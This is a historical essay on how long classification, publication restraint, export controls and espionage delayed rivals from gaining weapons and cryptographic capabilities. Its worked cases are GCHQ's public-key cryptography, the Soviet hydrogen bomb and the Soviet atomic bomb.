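# How Long Secrecy and Controls Delayed the Spread of Dangerous Weapons Knowledge

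## What is kept back, and what counts as delay

Governments, and sometimes scientists acting on their own, restrict knowledge that could help someone else build a weapon or bypass a defence. A government can classify the knowledge so that only people with official clearance may see it. Researchers can practise publication restraint, which means withholding or delaying a finding, either by choice or on request. Export controls require a firm or laboratory to get the government's permission before sending goods, software or technical data abroad. States and scientists have tried one or more of these measures on nuclear weapons, nerve agents, encryption software and influenza research. Companies that build AI systems now also impose restrictions, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or keeping its parameters private.

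Such measures rarely last forever, and the people who run them know it. Quist (1993), who set out the principles of the American classification system for the Department of Energy in *Security Classification of Information*, claims only that classification delays disclosure, or "buys time". The people he quotes disagree about how much. Hanson Baldwin, a military journalist, held in 1946 that nobody can keep a military secret for long. Two years later Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, said that this sort of view "flies in the face of the facts", and pointed to work on submarine detection that had stayed secret through the war. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and warned against counting on more than one year for anything vital. These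 are all judgments about how long information stays secret, but a secret can last for decades without delaying anyone.

### Delay and the counterfactual date

Delay means the time between the date when a rival would have gained a capability without the restriction and the date when it did gain it. The date without the restriction is a counterfactual date, an estimate of when something would have happened had one thing been different. As a sum:

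delay = actual date − counterfactual date

The delay caused by secrecy can be much shorter than the time a secret is kept, as an invented example shows. Country A works out how to make an alloy for jet engines in 1950 and keeps the recipe secret until 1970. Country B wants the alloy too, but doesn't finish building furnaces hot enough to make it until 1957. Without A's recipe, its metallurgists need three years of work with the furnaces to find one, so B starts making the alloy in 1960. If A had published the recipe in 1950, B would still have had to wait for its furnaces and would have started in 1957. Secrecy therefore delayed B by three years, although A kept the recipe secret for twenty.

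A kept its secret for twenty years and had the alloy to itself for ten, but the secrecy delayed B by three. Even that delay depends on when the metallurgists could start their trials. If they could have used a small laboratory oven while the builders were still at work, and had the recipe by 1957, the secrecy would not have delayed B at all, even though A would still have kept its secret for twenty years.

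Quist's measure, "lead time", is closer to delay than the age of a secret is, because it also uses as its baseline the time the information would have taken to travel without classification. But lead time covers only the arrival of information, and a country with a recipe does not yet have an alloy. B got the recipe about ten years late and the alloy three years late.

An estimate of delay also depends on which single change to history one imagines. Asking how much later the Soviet atomic bomb would have come without spying estimates the time that spying saved. To estimate how long American secrecy delayed the Soviet programme, one has to imagine instead that the Americans published everything, which is a much larger change and makes the bomb's date harder to estimate.

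Delaying a rival is also different from keeping a lead over it. A country can stay ahead by slowing its rival or by moving faster itself, and secrecy may hinder its own progress. In 1945 the physicist Louis Ridenour argued for "security by achievement", which meant leaving scientific information open so that a country's own researchers could use it to stay ahead (summarised by Quist in the chapter *Subjective and Objective Secrets*). The Defense Science Board panel cited microwave electronics and computing, where it believed the American lead grew after the government decided in 1946 to release its wartime research. If that is right, a restriction could delay a rival by a year and still reduce the lead of the country that imposed it.

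### The critical path

B went without a recipe for ten years, but this delayed it by only three because it was waiting for furnaces anyway. In most projects some steps have to wait for others, and the chain of steps that takes longest, called the critical path, sets the finishing date. Time saved or lost on any other step doesn't change that date unless the step becomes so late that it joins the critical path.

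Missing information delays a weapons programme only if it holds up a step for longer than that step has to spare. The same is true of a kitchen refit in which the cupboards take eight weeks to arrive and the plasterer needs one week on the walls before anyone can hang them. If the plasterer cannot start for five weeks, the walls are ready in week six and the kitchen is still finished on time. If he cannot start for ten weeks, the walls are ready in week eleven and the kitchen is three weeks late. He can be absent for up to seven weeks without delaying the kitchen. Stolen information works in the same way. A document that saves a weapons programme two years on a step with three years to spare does not help the programme finish sooner.

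Weapons programmes add a further complication because there may be more than one route to a weapon. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) diagrammed the requirements for the bomb, using "and" to join steps that were all needed and "or" to join alternatives. Every project needed the idea of a chain reaction, but a bomb could use either uranium-235 or plutonium, and there were several ways of getting the uranium-235. Keeping back something that every route needs can delay a whole programme, while keeping back something that only one route needs delays it by at most the extra time the next best route takes. Ord's diagram leaves out the order and length of the steps, so it can help researchers look for a critical path but does not yield one by itself.

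### Four things a restriction might hold back

Ridenour told a Senate committee in 1946 that people were using the word "secret" for two different things. One is like a number he thinks of and tells nobody, which nobody else can find out. The other is like the critical mass of uranium-235, the amount that a bomb needs, which another physicist can measure even if Ridenour keeps it to himself. By withholding it, he is only saying that "you must find it out for yourself, without my help". Quist calls the first kind a subjective secret (his example is the date of an invasion) and the second an objective secret. The science and engineering behind weapons are objective secrets, so it makes much more sense to ask how long a restriction delays a rival than whether it will keep the rival ignorant for good.

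The smallest objective secret is the existence secret, the fact that a weapon or method is possible or that someone is working on it. Ord counts the feasibility of the atomic bomb among the most important secrets of the war, although it is a single bit of information. Before 1945, a government that paid for a bomb project risked spending a fortune and getting nothing, and it could not tell whether success was years or decades away. Ord compares its position to an auction in which every bidder pays, including the losers. Once somebody else has shown that a weapon works, most of that risk disappears. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project (the American wartime bomb programme), therefore hid the whole project, not only its results. According to the historian Wellerstein, the worry was that publicity would make rival scientists work faster.

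Using a weapon gives away the existence secret. Shapin (2021), in *Loose Talk*, a review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, notes that from the day of Hiroshima everyone knew such a bomb was possible. The Defense Science Board panel went further, saying that nobody had ever kept a truly important discovery of this sort secret. That fits the Soviet case, at least, since Stalin probably knew about the bomb from a spy before President Truman mentioned it to him.

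Design knowledge is written or drawn information on how a weapon or method works, such as drawings, recipes, calculations and test results. It tends to be bulky, and usually only specialists can follow it. An exception is the central idea of the hydrogen bomb, which Wellerstein, quoted by Shapin, said would fit on the back of a napkin. The Defense Science Board panel thought secrecy was most worthwhile for knowledge of this kind late in development, when it covers detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques. This makes some sense, since two engineering teams are unlikely to arrive at the same blueprint, unlike two physicists measuring the same constant of nature. But a rival needs only a blueprint that works. Groves told Congress in 1945 that his scientists had found one way to solve their hundreds of technical problems and that there were probably several.

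Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and can hardly pass on in documents. A good welder, for example, could not write down everything the job takes. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, describe it as "embodied in people rather than words, equations, or diagrams". They think nuclear weapons depend on it so heavily that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would, in a qualified sense, have uninvented the bomb. Groves treated the skill of American workers and managers as a separate class of the project's secrets, called it the biggest, and did not expect any other nation to acquire it quickly.

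Materials and equipment are not knowledge, but any account of delay must include them, because a shortage of them can hide the effect of a secret, as B's missing furnaces did. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a state needs for a bomb, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money and a test site, as well as physicists and chemists.

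### What each measure can reach

A classification order can cover the existence secret and design knowledge. *Removing Knowledge* (Galison, 2004) points out that American officials may classify even the fact that the government is interested in something. But an order works only on what the government controls. Under the rules as they stood in 1993, described in Quist's chapter *Can the Information Be Controlled by the Government?*, officials could not usefully classify published work or the view of a factory from a public road. Nuclear weapons data are a special case, secret under American law from the moment someone writes them down, even if the writer has never worked for the government. An American order does not bind a foreign laboratory that makes the same finding unless the laboratory's own government agrees to cooperate, as Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany did in 1960 over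 the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium. Classification can limit the spread of tacit knowledge only by silencing the people who have it, and it cannot stop a shipment of ore.

Publication restraint can hold back design knowledge that has not yet been published. It can also protect an existence secret, the fact that something is possible, but only while every group that has made the discovery withholds it. Restraint does not keep practical skill or materials such as uranium from a country, because papers don't supply them.

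Export controls are the natural measure for materials and equipment. Quist says that secrecy can protect scientific and technical information, but that a government needs something else, such as export controls, to keep industrial skills and strategic materials from an adversary. Export controls can also apply to design knowledge, in the form of technical data. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001), a handout from an association of American research universities, reproduces rules under which a conversation, a foreigner's visual inspection of a plant, or the use abroad of experience gained in the United States could each count as releasing controlled technology. On paper, then, export controls also cover tacit knowledge, though it is less clear how an official would stop an engineer from using what he remembers. The same rules exempted most published work and fundamental research. Export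 controls cannot protect an existence secret, because requiring a licence for a device reveals that the device matters.

### Three finishing lines

The length of a delay depends on who has to have the weapon before it counts as having spread. That may be the first rival state, many states, or small groups such as terrorist cells.

The first rival state is the hardest to delay. It has good scientists, a large budget and a spy service, and it may already be working on the problem. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

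Spread to many states was slower. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. According to Shapin, Wellerstein doubts that secrecy did much to slow the spread. He gives more weight to diplomacy, treaties and export controls on components that are difficult to make, and says that dropping all the secrecy tomorrow would not make the world measurably more dangerous. This is a historian's judgement rather than a measurement, but it does address the relevant question of how much difference secrecy makes.

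Small groups have little money and no industry. Shapin argues that to get a nuclear weapon, they would have less need to steal secrets than to find people with the know-how, the material, or a stray bomb. Missing information might matter more for a weapon that doesn't require a large industrial plant. The Defense Science Board panel said that secrecy works far better against "restrained friends or against incompetents" than against a determined adversary, but that neither group poses a serious threat. That was reasonable for a panel thinking about the Soviet Union, but a small group may be both incompetent in the panel's sense and dangerous. Secrecy that a superpower gets through in a year or two could still delay such a group for a long time.

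### How a secret ends

A withheld finding can reach others in four ways. They can discover it independently. Someone with access can pass it on without permission, as a spy or through a deliberate or careless leak. The holder can release it deliberately, as the American government did when it published an official history of the bomb project within days of Hiroshima. Or outsiders can infer it from visible clues, as Soviet scientists did in 1940 when they noticed that the names of prominent physicists were vanishing from the journals and concluded that the United States must be working on a bomb.

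Inference is a difficult case because the restriction itself can supply the clue. According to Ord, American officials removed one sentence from that official history before its second release. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and inferred from the missing sentence which problem to take seriously.

All four can be under way at once, and the secret ends with whichever comes first. Quist offers a formula in which the chance of a leak grows with the number of people who know, so a government can lower that chance by telling fewer people. But this does not make a rival's own laboratory less likely to find the answer. If that laboratory will have it in eighteen months, catching every spy can delay the rival by eighteen months at most.

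## Independent discovery: how soon someone else finds the same thing

Even if nobody leaks or steals a secret, a rival may find the same thing without help. Scholars have been collecting examples of independent discovery for about two centuries. Their lists may make secrets seem shorter-lived than they are, because the lists have some odd features and few of the people on them were working in secret.

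### Lists of multiple discoveries

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The list had 148 cases, according to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?* According to Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six the electric railway. Ogburn and Thomas thought that once railways and electric motors existed, someone was bound to combine them, and that it hardly mattered who did.

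The sociologist Robert Merton later studied such cases, which he called "multiples". By 1961 he had found 261 of them, according to Brian Potter's article *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that the idea of multiples was itself a multiple, since people had been arriving at it independently for at least a century and a half.

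For anyone holding a secret, the gap between the discoverers matters more than the number of cases. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent only a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the same office. The gap can also be long. Bell Labs sought to patent the transistor in 1948, 22 years after the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had filed for a similar device, and Potter counts that as a multiple too. A popular account, Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*, puts most of Ogburn and Thomas's cases within the same decade. If that is right, a government would probably struggle to keep a secret for thirty years, but the finding doesn't show whether it could keep one for three.

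Ogburn and Thomas listed only inventions that had more than one inventor, so their list cannot show how common such cases are. Potter tried to fix this by taking about 190 inventions from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, all from between 1800 and 1970, and then looking for rivals to each. For 105, he found at least a serious parallel attempt or an earlier description that could plausibly have worked. For 72, or 38 per cent, someone else had succeeded or come close. Even though Potter chose famous inventions and counted near misses, his results do not support the legal scholar Mark Lemley's much stronger claim, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, that almost all significant new technologies have two or more independent inventors.

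Similar dates don't prove that two inventors worked independently. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways of vulcanising rubber, but Hancock apparently began only after getting a sample of Goodyear's rubber. Potter left out such cases where he could spot them, but says he will have made some mistakes. Weapons programmes with similar dates may not be independent either, since one might have used documents stolen from the other.

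It is also hard to say when two people have found the same thing. Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*, gives the example of X-rays, which Wilhelm Röntgen discovered in 1895. Six years earlier, an experimenter at the University of Pennsylvania and a friend had made similar pictures and filed them away. William Crookes, who invented the tube that Röntgen's work relied on, noticed that photographic plates fogged near it and returned them to the manufacturer as defective. One could call this a multiple discovery with three or four discoverers, or say that only Röntgen discovered anything. Ione tells a similar story about penicillin. Others had made much the same observation fifty years before Alexander Fleming followed it up in 1928. The stricter reading is the right one for judging when a rival gains a capability, because a laboratory that has seen an effect and filed it away does not have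 the capability.

### What luck alone would produce

A long list of multiples, discoveries made independently by more than one person, does not show that any of the discoveries was inevitable. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued that luck would produce many multiples, and he calculated how many with the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting rare, unconnected events.

Imagine a large stock of ideas waiting for someone to find them, and a large number of researchers who each have a small chance of finding any given one. One researcher's success makes no difference to another's. Let μ be the average number of discoverers per idea, including the ideas that nobody finds. The chance that exactly k people find a particular idea is then

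P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is k × (k − 1) × … × 1, with 0! equal to 1.

If there are 1,000 ideas and μ is 1, so that each idea has one discoverer on average, the formula gives 368 ideas that nobody finds, 368 with one discoverer, 184 with two, 61 with three, and 19 with four or more. Researchers therefore find 632 ideas, 264 of them more than once, so multiples make up 264/632, or about 42 per cent, of the ideas found.

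In this imaginary history, more than a third of the ideas were never discovered, and 264 were multiples. Somebody compiling a list of the multiples could easily decide that discoveries are inevitable once the time is right, because there would be no record of the ideas that nobody had.

The odds are worse for a laboratory that wants to keep a new discovery secret. The 1,000 ideas have 1,000 discoverers in total. Of these, 368 are the only person to find their idea, and the other 632 find an idea that someone else also finds. A discoverer picked at random therefore has a 63 per cent chance of having found the same thing as someone else. This is higher than the 42 per cent of discovered ideas that are multiples, because each multiple has at least two discoverers.

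Potter's 38 per cent would correspond to a μ of about 0.9, close to the value in the example. But the model gives only the chance that someone else eventually finds an idea, not how long that takes. It also treats all ideas as equally attractive to researchers, which they aren't.

### Ordinary ideas and important ones

The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviewed studies that look for duplicates across a whole field's output. They find far fewer than the lists suggest. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed nearly 2,000 scientists, and 1.2 per cent said that somebody had beaten them to the result they were working on. If the average project was half finished, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. Hill and Stein (2020) studied structural biologists, who deposit their models of proteins in a shared databank before publication, and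 found that two teams had done the same work on 2.9 per cent of proteins. The rate for patents was lower still, at about 0.02 per cent. Between 1998 and 2014 the American patent office decided 1,329 disputes in which applicants claimed the same invention, against some 6.3 million successful applications over a similar period.

Clancy turns these figures into an annual rate. He assumes that a project takes a year and carries a 2 to 3 per cent risk that someone else will publish first, and that this risk would stay the same each year if the original researcher gave up. The chance that nobody has made the discovery after twenty years is then between 54 and 67 per cent.

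A yearly risk of this kind is a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a secret still held is lost. If the hazard rate is h per year and never changes, the chance that the secret survives t years is (1 − h)^t. Small differences in h add up to large differences in how long a secret lasts:

| Yearly chance of independent discovery | Still undiscovered after 5 years | Still undiscovered after 20 years | Even odds of discovery reached after |
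|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 88% | 60% | 27 years |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 7 years |
| 20% | 33% | 1% | 3 years |

The first row is roughly Clancy's figure for an ordinary research paper. He uses 10 per cent to illustrate what an important idea might face, and there are reasons to think the figure is higher for important ideas. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular cluster of proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median one. Proteins that more than one team had solved also earned more citations over five years, 26 against 17. Clancy concludes that scientists would rediscover the main ideas of science if they were lost, but that many minor ones would stay lost. Ideas that look important only in hindsight are the most likely to stay lost, because few people were trying to find them.

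Other researchers are likely to find a weapon's central idea on their own, at least once governments want the weapon. They are less likely to arrive independently at the same drawings and manufacturing methods, which fits the Defense Science Board panel's view that secrecy is most worthwhile late in development.

Merton saw that the chance of independent discovery depends on how many people are looking. Historians know who made a discovery, but usually don't know how many others worked on the problem and failed. So they can't say how many researchers it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. Merton worried about research funders who gave only one team a grant for each problem to avoid waste. He warned that a discovery that would have been inevitable with ten teams at work might be far from inevitable with one. By the same reasoning, keeping a weapon's existence secret lowers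 the chance in any given year that foreign scientists will discover its design, because fewer of them are looking for it.

Clancy's rates describe open science, and they may understate or overstate how often secret findings are rediscovered. Once a result is published, the people best able to find it again read about it and move on to something else, so his figures miss rediscoveries that would have happened if the result had stayed secret. But scientists who publish openly also read the same papers and use the same instruments, which is part of why they reach the same results. A rival cut off from those papers may lack the earlier steps as well as the last one.

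### Scientists cut off from each other

Scientists on opposite sides of the First World War lost touch, though no one had a particular discovery to hide. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and citations to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent. Clancy describes how Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) compared the titles of papers from the two camps. Before 1914, an American paper was about as similar to its nearest German counterparts as to its nearest American ones. The similarity between the two sides' papers then fell every year until the war ended. The two communities had begun to work on different things, so they stopped finding the same things in parallel.

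During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians around Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold developed fields that Americans hardly touched. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stumped by a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might have known the answer. When contacts reopened, he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on such problems. A finding can therefore stay unknown to one side for decades, even when that side has many excellent mathematicians.

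A weapons secret is unlikely to last as long. American mathematicians were not racing to reproduce Kolmogorov's results, and most did not know they existed. Two governments that want the same weapon are working on the same problem from the start.

### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and somebody had to carry it safely between them. Public-key cryptography removes the need to deliver a secret key by giving each user two keys, a public key that they publish and a private key that they keep secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it.

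Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discovered this in secret. Steven Bellovin of Columbia University, in *The Prehistory of Public Key Cryptography*, dates the idea to 1970, when James Ellis proved that such a system was possible but had no practical way to build one. (Bruce Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, puts Ellis's paper in 1960, which looks like a slip.) Ellis built on a wartime suggestion by an unknown researcher at Bell Labs that the receiver of a message could add noise to the line and later subtract it. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, and the sender would need no key. In 1973 Clifford Cocks found a practical method, essentially the one now known as RSA. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson described another, which lets two parties who share no secret agree on a key over an open line.

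Outside researchers made the same discovery in 1976. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Patrick Bomgardner's short history for the National Security Agency (NSA), reconstructs the sequence from classified papers. In June, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman presented the general idea at a computing conference but could not yet make it work. In July, Ellis wrote in another secret paper that the idea was sound but that Diffie and Hellman had little notion of how to implement it. A month later they had a working method, which used the same mathematics as Williamson's. On 15 October, an NSA official, Andrew Arenth, wrote a memorandum recording that the idea was no longer secret. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman developed RSA in 1977.

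| Finding | At GCHQ | In the open | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | about 6 years |
| RSA | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | about 4 years |
| Key agreement over an open line | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | about 2 years |

The outsiders made the two practical discoveries in the opposite order from GCHQ, which is some evidence that nobody was copying. Schneier argues that GCHQ had the mathematics but missed its uses. An army hands out keys down its chain of command and rarely needs to talk to strangers, whereas businesses and private citizens do so all the time. He also says the British did not think of digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message.

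GCHQ's secrecy delayed everyone else by perhaps three years, though this is a guess with a wide margin on either side. The agency stayed silent for 27 years, but the delay must have been shorter, because public-key cryptography was already in wide use when GCHQ acknowledged its work in December 1997. The gaps in the table are a better guide, but they show how far ahead GCHQ was, not how long secrecy held others back. The three-year estimate assumes that outsiders would have worked at GCHQ's pace. Its staff needed three years to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method, so outsiders who read the proof in 1970 would have had a practical method in 1973, three years before they did. They might have been faster, since there were more of them, or they might have ignored the proof as a curiosity.

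The short wait in this case also doesn't show that waits are usually short. The public knows about GCHQ's work because outsiders had found the same things, which left the agency little reason to stay silent. If GCHQ made another discovery in 1970 that nobody has repeated, it may well still be secret. Ogburn and Thomas's list has the same fault, which is harder to correct when the discoveries are secret.

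The NSA may have discovered public-key cryptography earlier still. Bobby Inman, a former director of the agency, claimed that it had the idea ten years before Diffie and Hellman, which would lengthen the gap to a decade, but he offered no proof. Bellovin finds some support for the claim in the NSA's secure telephone project, which seems to have begun in the mid-1970s, and in the recollections of Jim Frazer, a retired senior NSA official. Frazer traced the invention to a memorandum on controlling nuclear weapons that President Kennedy signed in 1962. Schneier is less convinced, and notes that the NSA did not build the telephone until the 1980s. Arenth's memorandum also counts against Inman's claim. Arenth, an NSA official, credited the method that Diffie and Hellman published to Williamson's paper of 1974, which would be strange if his own agency had found it in the 1960s. But he may not have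 been told, and a discovery kept secret even from the agency's own staff could leave very little trace.

### The hydrogen bomb

American and Soviet designers of the hydrogen bomb both knew what they were looking for. The Americans' first scheme did not work, and Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam came up with the idea behind a workable bomb in the spring of 1951. Soviet designers reached the equivalent, which they called the "Third Idea", in early 1954, a little under three years later, according to David Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*.

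Whether the Soviet discovery was independent has been in dispute since before it happened. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, had passed on a great deal about the early American work. In May 1952 the physicist Hans Bethe told the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission that this information would have done the Soviets little good. He said the Americans had learned by 1950 that every important point of their early programme was wrong, so anyone who followed it would have failed in the same way. Teller disagreed. He thought the early ideas could well lead to the right one if modified, and feared that Fuchs had also given away a principle on which the successful design depended.

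Each was partly right. Holloway draws on a history by German Goncharov, who had worked at the main Soviet weapons laboratory since the 1950s. Goncharov shows that Fuchs did pass on the principle, a vital piece of the answer, although Fuchs later denied this to the FBI. But the Soviet designers did not see its use, and until about March 1951 neither did Teller or Ulam. The stolen information also included the failed American scheme, and Soviet scientists kept working on a version of it until early 1954. Bethe's prediction about where the information would lead them was therefore largely correct.

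Fallout is another possible source of hints, because other countries can collect and analyse the debris that a test leaves in the atmosphere. In November 1952 the United States tested a device, code-named Mike, based on the new idea. According to Goncharov, Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from its debris. The first Soviet hydrogen bomb, tested in August 1953, was of a different type devised by Andrei Sakharov, which Goncharov considers an original Soviet design.

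Goncharov's account calls for some caution because he spent his career in the programme he describes, relied largely on an archive closed to foreign scholars, and wrote during a bitter argument in Russia over whether its scientists or its spies deserved the credit. Still, he says that intelligence first aroused Soviet interest in the weapon and that American decisions and tests repeatedly made the work more urgent, so his account is not simply a defence of the scientists. The Soviet designers seem to have found the Third Idea for themselves, but they were looking for it partly because they knew what the Americans were doing.

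The Soviet programme already existed and was stuck on a scheme that could not work, so the missing idea was probably what held it up. If the Americans had published the idea in 1951, the Soviet bomb might have come up to three years sooner. If they had hidden their interest in the weapon altogether, the Soviet search might have started later or gone more slowly, and the delay could have been longer.

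Britain tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1957, China in 1967 and France in 1968. The three governments did not all begin looking in 1951, so the intervals of six, sixteen and seventeen years from that date don't reliably measure how long each search took. Each country had to develop an atomic bomb first, and China and France did not test one until the 1960s. By the time they could make serious use of the idea, they also knew for certain that a hydrogen bomb was possible.

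## Espionage and the Soviet atomic bomb

The first Soviet atomic bomb was a copy of the American plutonium bomb, although Soviet designers later worked out the central idea of the hydrogen bomb themselves. Spies at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, sent Moscow a description of the plutonium bomb before the Americans tested it in July 1945, and the Soviet Union exploded its copy on 29 August 1949. By most estimates, spying saved the Soviet Union one to three years. These estimates do not show how much American secrecy still delayed the Soviet bomb.

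### What reached Moscow

The science behind the bomb was never secret. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin in 1938 that uranium atoms can split, a process called fission. Any well-informed physicist could then see the basis for a chain reaction, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a US Department of Energy history. The historian David Holloway recounts in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, calculated in 1941 that a bomb would need kilograms of enriched uranium rather than tons. They relied on a paper that Rudolf Peierls had published in Britain and had himself used to reach the same conclusion in a secret memorandum for the British government. Germany invaded before Zeldovich and Khariton could publish, and their work stopped.

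The first important stolen document came from Britain. In July 1941 a committee of physicists known as MAUD reported that a bomb was feasible and might take two or three years. Moscow had the report by October. The spy was probably John Cairncross, private secretary to a British official, though he denied it in 1993.

The most useful spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain. He offered his services to Soviet intelligence in late 1941, while working on the British project, and was at Los Alamos by the end of 1944. From there he warned Moscow of a problem that Soviet scientists could not yet have found, because they had no plutonium to study. Plutonium from a reactor undergoes so much spontaneous fission that the simplest kind of bomb, which shoots one piece of material into another, would fizzle. A plutonium bomb needs implosion, in which explosives compress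 the plutonium. In *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), a set of essays on Michael Gordin's history *Red Cloud at Dawn*, two reviewers call this warning the most valuable information Moscow got from Los Alamos. Fuchs followed it in June 1945 with a detailed description of the bomb.

Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, volunteered to spy and began passing on information about implosion in November 1944. He knew less than Fuchs, but what he sent confirmed Fuchs's account. David Greenglass, an army machinist, sent material through his brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass did not know that the others were spying, which made their reports more convincing because the Americans would have found it harder to plant the same false story with all three.

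Historians only recently identified a fourth Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) identified him from FBI files. He was an army engineer who worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946 and helped monitor the seismic effects of the first atomic test. In 1955 his former contact, a lawyer, wrote on a slip of paper that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb", then burned the paper. "The formula" could mean almost anything. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Story of Oscar Seborer* still ranks Fuchs as by far the most damaging of the laboratory's wartime spies.

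Other material came from outside Los Alamos. Alan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo spied on the reactor project in Canada, and in 1943 a source known to historians only by the code name QUANTUM supplied information on a method of enriching uranium. In the summer of 1944 a stranger left a package of secret papers at the Soviet consulate in New York, and Soviet intelligence never found out who he was. Haynes and Klehr, working with the former KGB officer Alexander Vassiliev, put the total at about 10,000 pages of technical material. The same American security system seems to have worked well against Germany and Japan, neither of which got a spy into the project.

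### The Smyth Report

The American government also released a good deal of information deliberately. On 12 August 1945 it published the Smyth Report, its official history of the Manhattan Project. General Groves hoped that one approved account would stop journalists and former employees from revealing more. James Conant, a science adviser close to the project, argued strongly for publication. The physicist Leo Szilard objected that the report "clearly indicates the road along which any other nations will have to travel".

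Soviet readers learned from the Smyth Report how large a successful project had to be and which general methods had worked. The report left out the design of the bomb, which Fuchs and Hall had already supplied. But Beria, the head of Stalin's secret police, could show the spies' reports to very few people, while anyone could read the Smyth Report. Gordin describes it as a checklist of problems to solve and a primer for the thousands of engineers and workers the project recruited.

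Barton Bernstein, one of the historians in Schweber and colleagues, says the Smyth Report's effect on the Soviet schedule is still unclear because so much about the Soviet project remains secret. Most estimates of the time saved by spying don't include the report's contribution. They assume that without spies, the Soviet Union would still have had the report and known from Hiroshima that the bomb worked.

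### How Kurchatov and Beria used the material

Beria did nothing with the MAUD report. German troops were advancing on Moscow, and a weapon that might be ready in three years was of little immediate use. One KGB officer, quoted in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), recalled that Beria also suspected a trick to make the Soviet Union waste huge resources on work that had no future. Stalin did not order a study of the bomb until 28 September 1942. By then he also had intelligence about German research and a letter from Georgii Flerov, a physicist who had noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing.

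Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who became the project's scientific director, saw the stolen file late in 1942. He concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. He wrote to a Communist Party official that spying had let them skip many laborious stages of research and learn new ways of solving problems.

Only Kurchatov and Beria had access to all the intelligence, though Khariton, the chief designer of the bomb, saw part of it. Kurchatov couldn't tell his other scientists where his ideas came from, so he suggested promising lines of research at meetings and seminars and let people work on them. He acquired a great reputation for scientific intuition. Many of the scientists assumed that another Soviet group had been working on the same problem.

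They also checked what the spies had sent. According to a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, Khariton's team had to verify everything because nobody could be sure that Fuchs's description was reliable. Schweber and Wellerstein describe separate teams set up for this purpose, with German scientists at their core. (Holloway gives the Germans a smaller part. He says that about 200 went to the Soviet Union, and that not all of them worked directly on the project.)

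In comments under *Why spy?* (2015), Wellerstein says that the time the theft saved is difficult to quantify because the Soviet scientists redid all of the work independently. That is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, but the theft could still have saved time. People can usually check an answer faster than they can find one, because they don't spend months on approaches that fail. The Soviet bomb designers were waiting for plutonium anyway, so they had time to check.

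### The critical path to August 1949

To make a plutonium bomb, the Soviet Union had to find uranium, then run a reactor that turned some of it into plutonium, and then extract the plutonium. It could design the bomb while doing this work.

| Step | Date | Main thing it waited for | Could stolen information shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to study a bomb | 28 September 1942 | Attention from leaders fighting a war | Yes, but Beria set the first reports aside |
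| Crash programme | 20 August 1945 | Stalin's decision, after Hiroshima | It could have, but did not |
| Uranium supply | From 1945 | Captured stocks and new mines | Hardly |
| Experimental reactor | December 1946 | Uranium and pure graphite | Somewhat |
| Production reactor | June 1948 | More uranium, and construction | Somewhat |
| Plutonium for a bomb | By August 1949 | Running the reactor and extraction plant | Somewhat |
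| Bomb design | From 1945, alongside the other steps | Theory, experiments and checking | Yes, a great deal |
| Test | 29 August 1949 | Plutonium and a finished design | Only through earlier steps |

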